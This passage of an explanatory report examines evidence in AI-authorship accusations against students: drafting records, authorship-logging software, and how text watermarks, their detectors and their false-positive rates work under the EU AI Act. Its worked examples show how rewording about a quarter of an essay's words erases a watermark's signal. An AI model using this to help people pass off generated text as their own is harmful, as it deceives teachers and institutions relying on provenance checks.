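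None of these students won by proving they wrote the work, which is unsurprising because most of the courts were not deciding that question. Students who can prove authorship may also persuade their colleges without suing, and colleges may settle some of the weaker cases before a judge rules. Court decisions are therefore a poor guide to what works for accused students in general. A final ruling in Rignol's case would test the theory better than another case like Newby's or Yang's, because Yale held a hearing, had several kinds of evidence and may still have punished him on a charge he had no chance to answer.

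## Watermarks and writing records as evidence of authorship

A finished essay contains little that could prove who wrote it, so the better evidence usually comes from the writing process. Yale sought such evidence when it asked Rignol for the file behind his exam answers, as did the Dartmouth committee that read the provost's chat logs. In Newby's case, his mother described several notebooks of handwritten notes, and a tutor in the university's Bridges programme had worked on the essay with him. Earlier versions may also have existed if he typed it in a program that saves automatically, though the press coverage mentions none. Marber's opinion discusses none of this evidence.

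### Drafts, notes and tutors

Handwritten notes can link a student to an essay's content. If Newby's notebooks contained the phrase "apostolic journeys", or notes on the outside works that Professor Oelze objected to, they would have directly addressed two of his complaints. But notes are seldom reliably dated, and a student could write them after an accusation or copy them from a chatbot. Crossed-out attempts, and reading notes that the student didn't use in the essay, are harder to fake than a clean outline.

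A tutor can confirm that a draft existed on a certain day and that the student could explain it. But the tutor would not know whether the student gave the draft to a chatbot afterwards, and a tutor who had helped too much might be reluctant to admit it. Appointment records and emailed drafts depend less on anyone's memory or candour.

Version history shows how a document changed over time. Google Docs saves dated versions automatically, and Microsoft Word does the same for files in Microsoft's online storage. A professor can see whether an essay was written over several days or added all at once. Pasted text appears as one large insertion, whether the student drafted it in another document or copied it from a chatbot.

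Newby's notebooks make a document's editing history harder to interpret, because a student who writes on paper and then types up the result leaves much the same history as one who copies from a chatbot in another window. Newby would need the notebooks to explain the history, and the two together would be far stronger evidence than either alone.

### Software that records the writing

Grammarly announced a tool called Authorship in August 2024, the month Newby enrolled. A student switches it on before starting to write. It then separates the text he typed from text he pasted, generated with AI or changed with Grammarly, and produces a report he can share. It cannot account for anything written before he switched it on.

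In 2025, too late for Newby, Turnitin released Clarity, an online workspace that colleges can provide for student writing. Teachers can review the drafting history, the pasted passages and the time spent. A college can also allow an AI assistant in the workspace and let teachers see how students used it. Clarity doesn't cover work done elsewhere, which for Newby would have included the notebooks and probably much of the tutoring.

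Neither product can establish where typed words came from. A student copying from his own handwritten draft would also produce a suspicious-looking log of steady typing with hardly any corrections.

Another drawback of Authorship for a student in Newby's position is that it requires Grammarly, which Adelphi now classes as generative AI. A student who installed Grammarly to protect himself could create evidence against himself. Professors who ban AI tools but welcome writing records would need to say that the recording function is allowed.

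How much a drafting record should count depends on how many students keep one. In the earlier illustration, a detector's flag makes it 82% likely that AI wrote the essay. If 70% of honest students and 10% of those who used AI could produce a convincing record, having one would lower the 82% to about 39%, and lacking one would raise it to about 93%. If only 20% of honest students and 2% of the others could produce one, lacking it would raise the 82% only to about 85%. Few students deliberately kept such records in 2024, so a college could not fairly have held it against Newby if he had none.

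By the same arithmetic, refusing to record looks more suspicious as more students record their writing, so a voluntary system can become compulsory in practice. This supports the privacy objection, because a detailed log exposes false starts, deleted sentences, pauses and working hours. A student with a language processing disorder may not want a professor to see how long each sentence took. The professor could also misread the log, for example by taking a burst of fluent writing after a tutoring session as a sign of AI.

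The 2026 dispute over Turnitin's user terms also gave students good reason to ask what the company does with the data. It would be less intrusive to let students keep the record and show it only if they are accused, and only to the people deciding the case.

### How a text watermark works

With a text watermark, the maker of an AI model marks the text as the model produces it. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually have several plausible choices for the next one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that steers these choices. Simplified to whole words, it works like this:

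1. The company keeps a secret key, which is in effect a very long number.
2. Before the model chooses each word, the software combines the key with the preceding words and uses the result to mark half of all possible next words as favoured. Different preceding words produce a different half.
3. The model becomes somewhat more likely to choose a favoured word.
4. To test a text, someone with the key works out the favoured half again at each position and counts how many of the words belong to it. This requires neither the model nor the student's prompt.

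Someone writing without the key will pick favoured words about half the time. In 200 words, the expected number of favoured words is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. A text with 125 favoured words is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 texts.

The watermark signal grows with the square root of the text's length. If 62.5% of the words are favoured, as in this example, a 50-word passage is only 1.8 standard deviations above chance, while an 800-word essay is 7.1 above it. The signal also depends on the model having several suitable words to choose from. A model completing "2 + 2 =" has almost no choice, so the watermark is weaker in mathematics than in ordinary prose.

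Changing one word affects later positions too, because that word helped determine the favoured halves for the words after it. If each half depends on the four preceding words, one change affects five positions. Suppose someone changes a quarter of the words at random. A position counts as before only if its own word and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Of the 25 surplus favoured words in the example, about six would remain. The count would fall to about 106, which is less than one standard deviation above chance.

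This scheme makes some words more likely than the model would have made them. The marks now in use are subtler. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a method he devised at OpenAI in 2022. A model already picks at random among plausible words, and his method uses the key to determine some of those choices. The text still looks like an ordinary sample of the model's writing, so marking it need not make it worse.

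### How often a watermark test is wrong

A watermark test has a great advantage over an ordinary detector because it does not depend on whether the writing sounds like a machine's. In principle, a student with a plain or unusually formal style is at no greater risk of being wrongly flagged than anyone else. The company can also calculate how often a given count would occur by chance and set the threshold accordingly.

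*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that that calculation can be misleading. An advertised false positive rate of 1% is often an average over all the keys a company might have chosen, but the company uses only one. If 90% of keys never flagged human writing and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average would be 1%, yet a company with one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of human writing. In the simple scheme, a key is bad if the words it favours after "the" happen to include many that people commonly write there.

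Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each watermark on collections of up to 10,000 unmarked texts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. For textGrain, OpenAI's new watermark, the actual rate exceeded 1.5% for at most 4.5% of the keys in any collection. They had to rebuild its detector from OpenAI's technical report, so the deployed detector may behave differently.

SynthID, Google's watermark, did much worse on some material. The researchers tested the version of its detector that they believe Google uses, which has a threshold set on a sample of human writing. When they set the threshold on ordinary web text, the detector worked well on similar text, but on computer code every key failed, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples. Code is very different from a history essay, but nearly every key failed on about half of the researchers' collections and almost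 none failed on the rest, so nobody should assume that student essays are safe without testing them.

For watermarks such as textGrain, they recommend a much stricter threshold, which lowers the target false-positive rate from 1% to 0.0025%, or one text in 40,000. In the 200-word example, the threshold would rise from about 117 favoured words to about 130, so the text with 125 would no longer count as marked. Detection drops only slightly in long texts, where their version of textGrain still caught 99.9% of marked 1,000-token passages, but it drops more in short ones. The remedy does not work for the SynthID detector because that detector's threshold is not calculated from theory.

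### The European rule and the companies' response

OpenAI did not adopt Aaronson's method in 2022. He writes that its leaders mostly worried that customers would leave for a competitor that did not mark its text. A legal duty on all companies to mark AI text removes much of that worry, and Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act created one. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that the rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to it.

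The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text so that machines can recognise it. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* quotes the act's requirement that the methods be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The accompanying code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The United States has no such federal requirement, though several states have acted, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Aaronson notes that California's law does not cover text.

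Anthropic went further than the European rule requires. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported models mark their text wherever the company offers Claude, including through other companies' cloud services. The supported models range from the newest, Claude Fable 5.2, to several released long before the rule took effect. The watermark is a version of SynthID, which Google already applies to most of the text its AI produces.

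OpenAI announced a narrower plan on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Over the following weeks, ChatGPT would start adding the textGrain mark to its text for eligible users in the EU. The default would not change elsewhere, but businesses building products on OpenAI's models could turn the mark on in any country.

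*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests on psychology text, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long and about 95% of those that were 400. Detection fell to 17% when 25% of the words were changed. This steep fall is expected because textGrain, like SynthID, uses the four preceding tokens. Detection was also substantially worse for mathematics, but a history essay is probably closer to psychology. A passage of 400 tokens is about 300 words, the minimum that Turnitin's detector accepts.

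Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that editing can leave a textGrain watermark undetectable when one like Aaronson's would still be detectable. They assume that as a text's length of n tokens grows, the share of positions that keep the mark shrinks like n⁻ᵖ and the model's uncertainty about its next token shrinks like n⁻ᑫ. The basic form of textGrain is detectable only if p + q is below ½, while the condition for Aaronson's method is that 2p + q is below 1, which is easier to meet whenever q is above zero. If p and q are both 0.3, for example, Aaronson's mark is detectable and textGrain's is not. The theorem does not give a detection rate for an essay of ordinary length, but it suggests that textGrain's weakness after editing comes partly from its design.

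### What this means for a student in New York

The table shows what would happen if a student in New York used one of these services at the end of 2026.

| Service | Does it mark the text? | Who can test for the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, in supported models | Organisations that Anthropic accepts, including educational ones |
| ChatGPT | Not by default | Organisations that OpenAI approves, but there would normally be no mark |
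| A writing tool built on OpenAI's models | Only if the tool's maker has switched the mark on | Organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Gemini, Google's chatbot | Yes, in most cases | Google heavily restricts access, according to Aaronson |

A negative watermark test would do little to clear a student. Each company's detector recognises only that company's mark, and text from the best-known chatbot normally has no mark outside Europe. Anthropic also warns that its mark may be undetectable in short or heavily edited text.

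A university such as Adelphi could apply for access to Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview, and to OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists academic institutions among eligible organisations, and the company decides case by case. Students cannot run the tests themselves. On 2 December 2026 the public still had no effective tools for checking text, according to *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), and Aaronson was "disappointed" by this.

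This would leave an accused student worse off in one respect than Newby was. Newby's parents could answer Turnitin's score with results from two other detectors. A student accused on the basis of a watermark would have to ask the college to repeat the test or trust the first result. A fair procedure would at least tell the student the length of the text tested, the threshold and how far the result exceeded it. The threshold matters because, at a false positive rate of 1%, a watermark result would be no stronger evidence than a flag from an ordinary detector with the same rate.

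Even a correct watermark result would not show what the AI did. Anthropic says that a mark means Claude may have generated or processed the text, and that people often use Claude to proofread or translate their own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that people drafted and Claude only tidied up. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) points out that Claude marks even text it has only proofread, which the EU rule exempts.

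This happens because a chatbot asked to correct an essay normally writes the whole text out again, choosing each token. Most of those choices follow the student's wording, so a light correction should leave a weaker mark than writing an essay from scratch. But Anthropic publishes no figures on the difference, and a long essay could contain enough reworded sentences to reach the threshold. A faint mark could equally come from an essay that Claude wrote and the student then edited.

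A watermark would not have resolved the disagreement over what Newby told Oelze about Grammarly. It would have been strong evidence against a student who denied any use of AI writing tools, provided the false positive rate was low enough, and it could have shown a breach of a syllabus that banned AI altogether. But it would not have shown that AI fabricated the essay, which was the accusation, because correcting the grammar with AI could also have left a watermark. Nor would it have shown who used the tool. OpenAI's detector does not identify the user, and a tutor who used a chatbot to tidy a draft's grammar would leave the same mark as the student.

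A watermark could not have helped establish who wrote Newby's essay, because ChatGPT did not mark its text in November 2024 and nobody can add a watermark later to show where a text came from. That left the notebooks and the tutor's recollections as the best evidence of how he wrote it.
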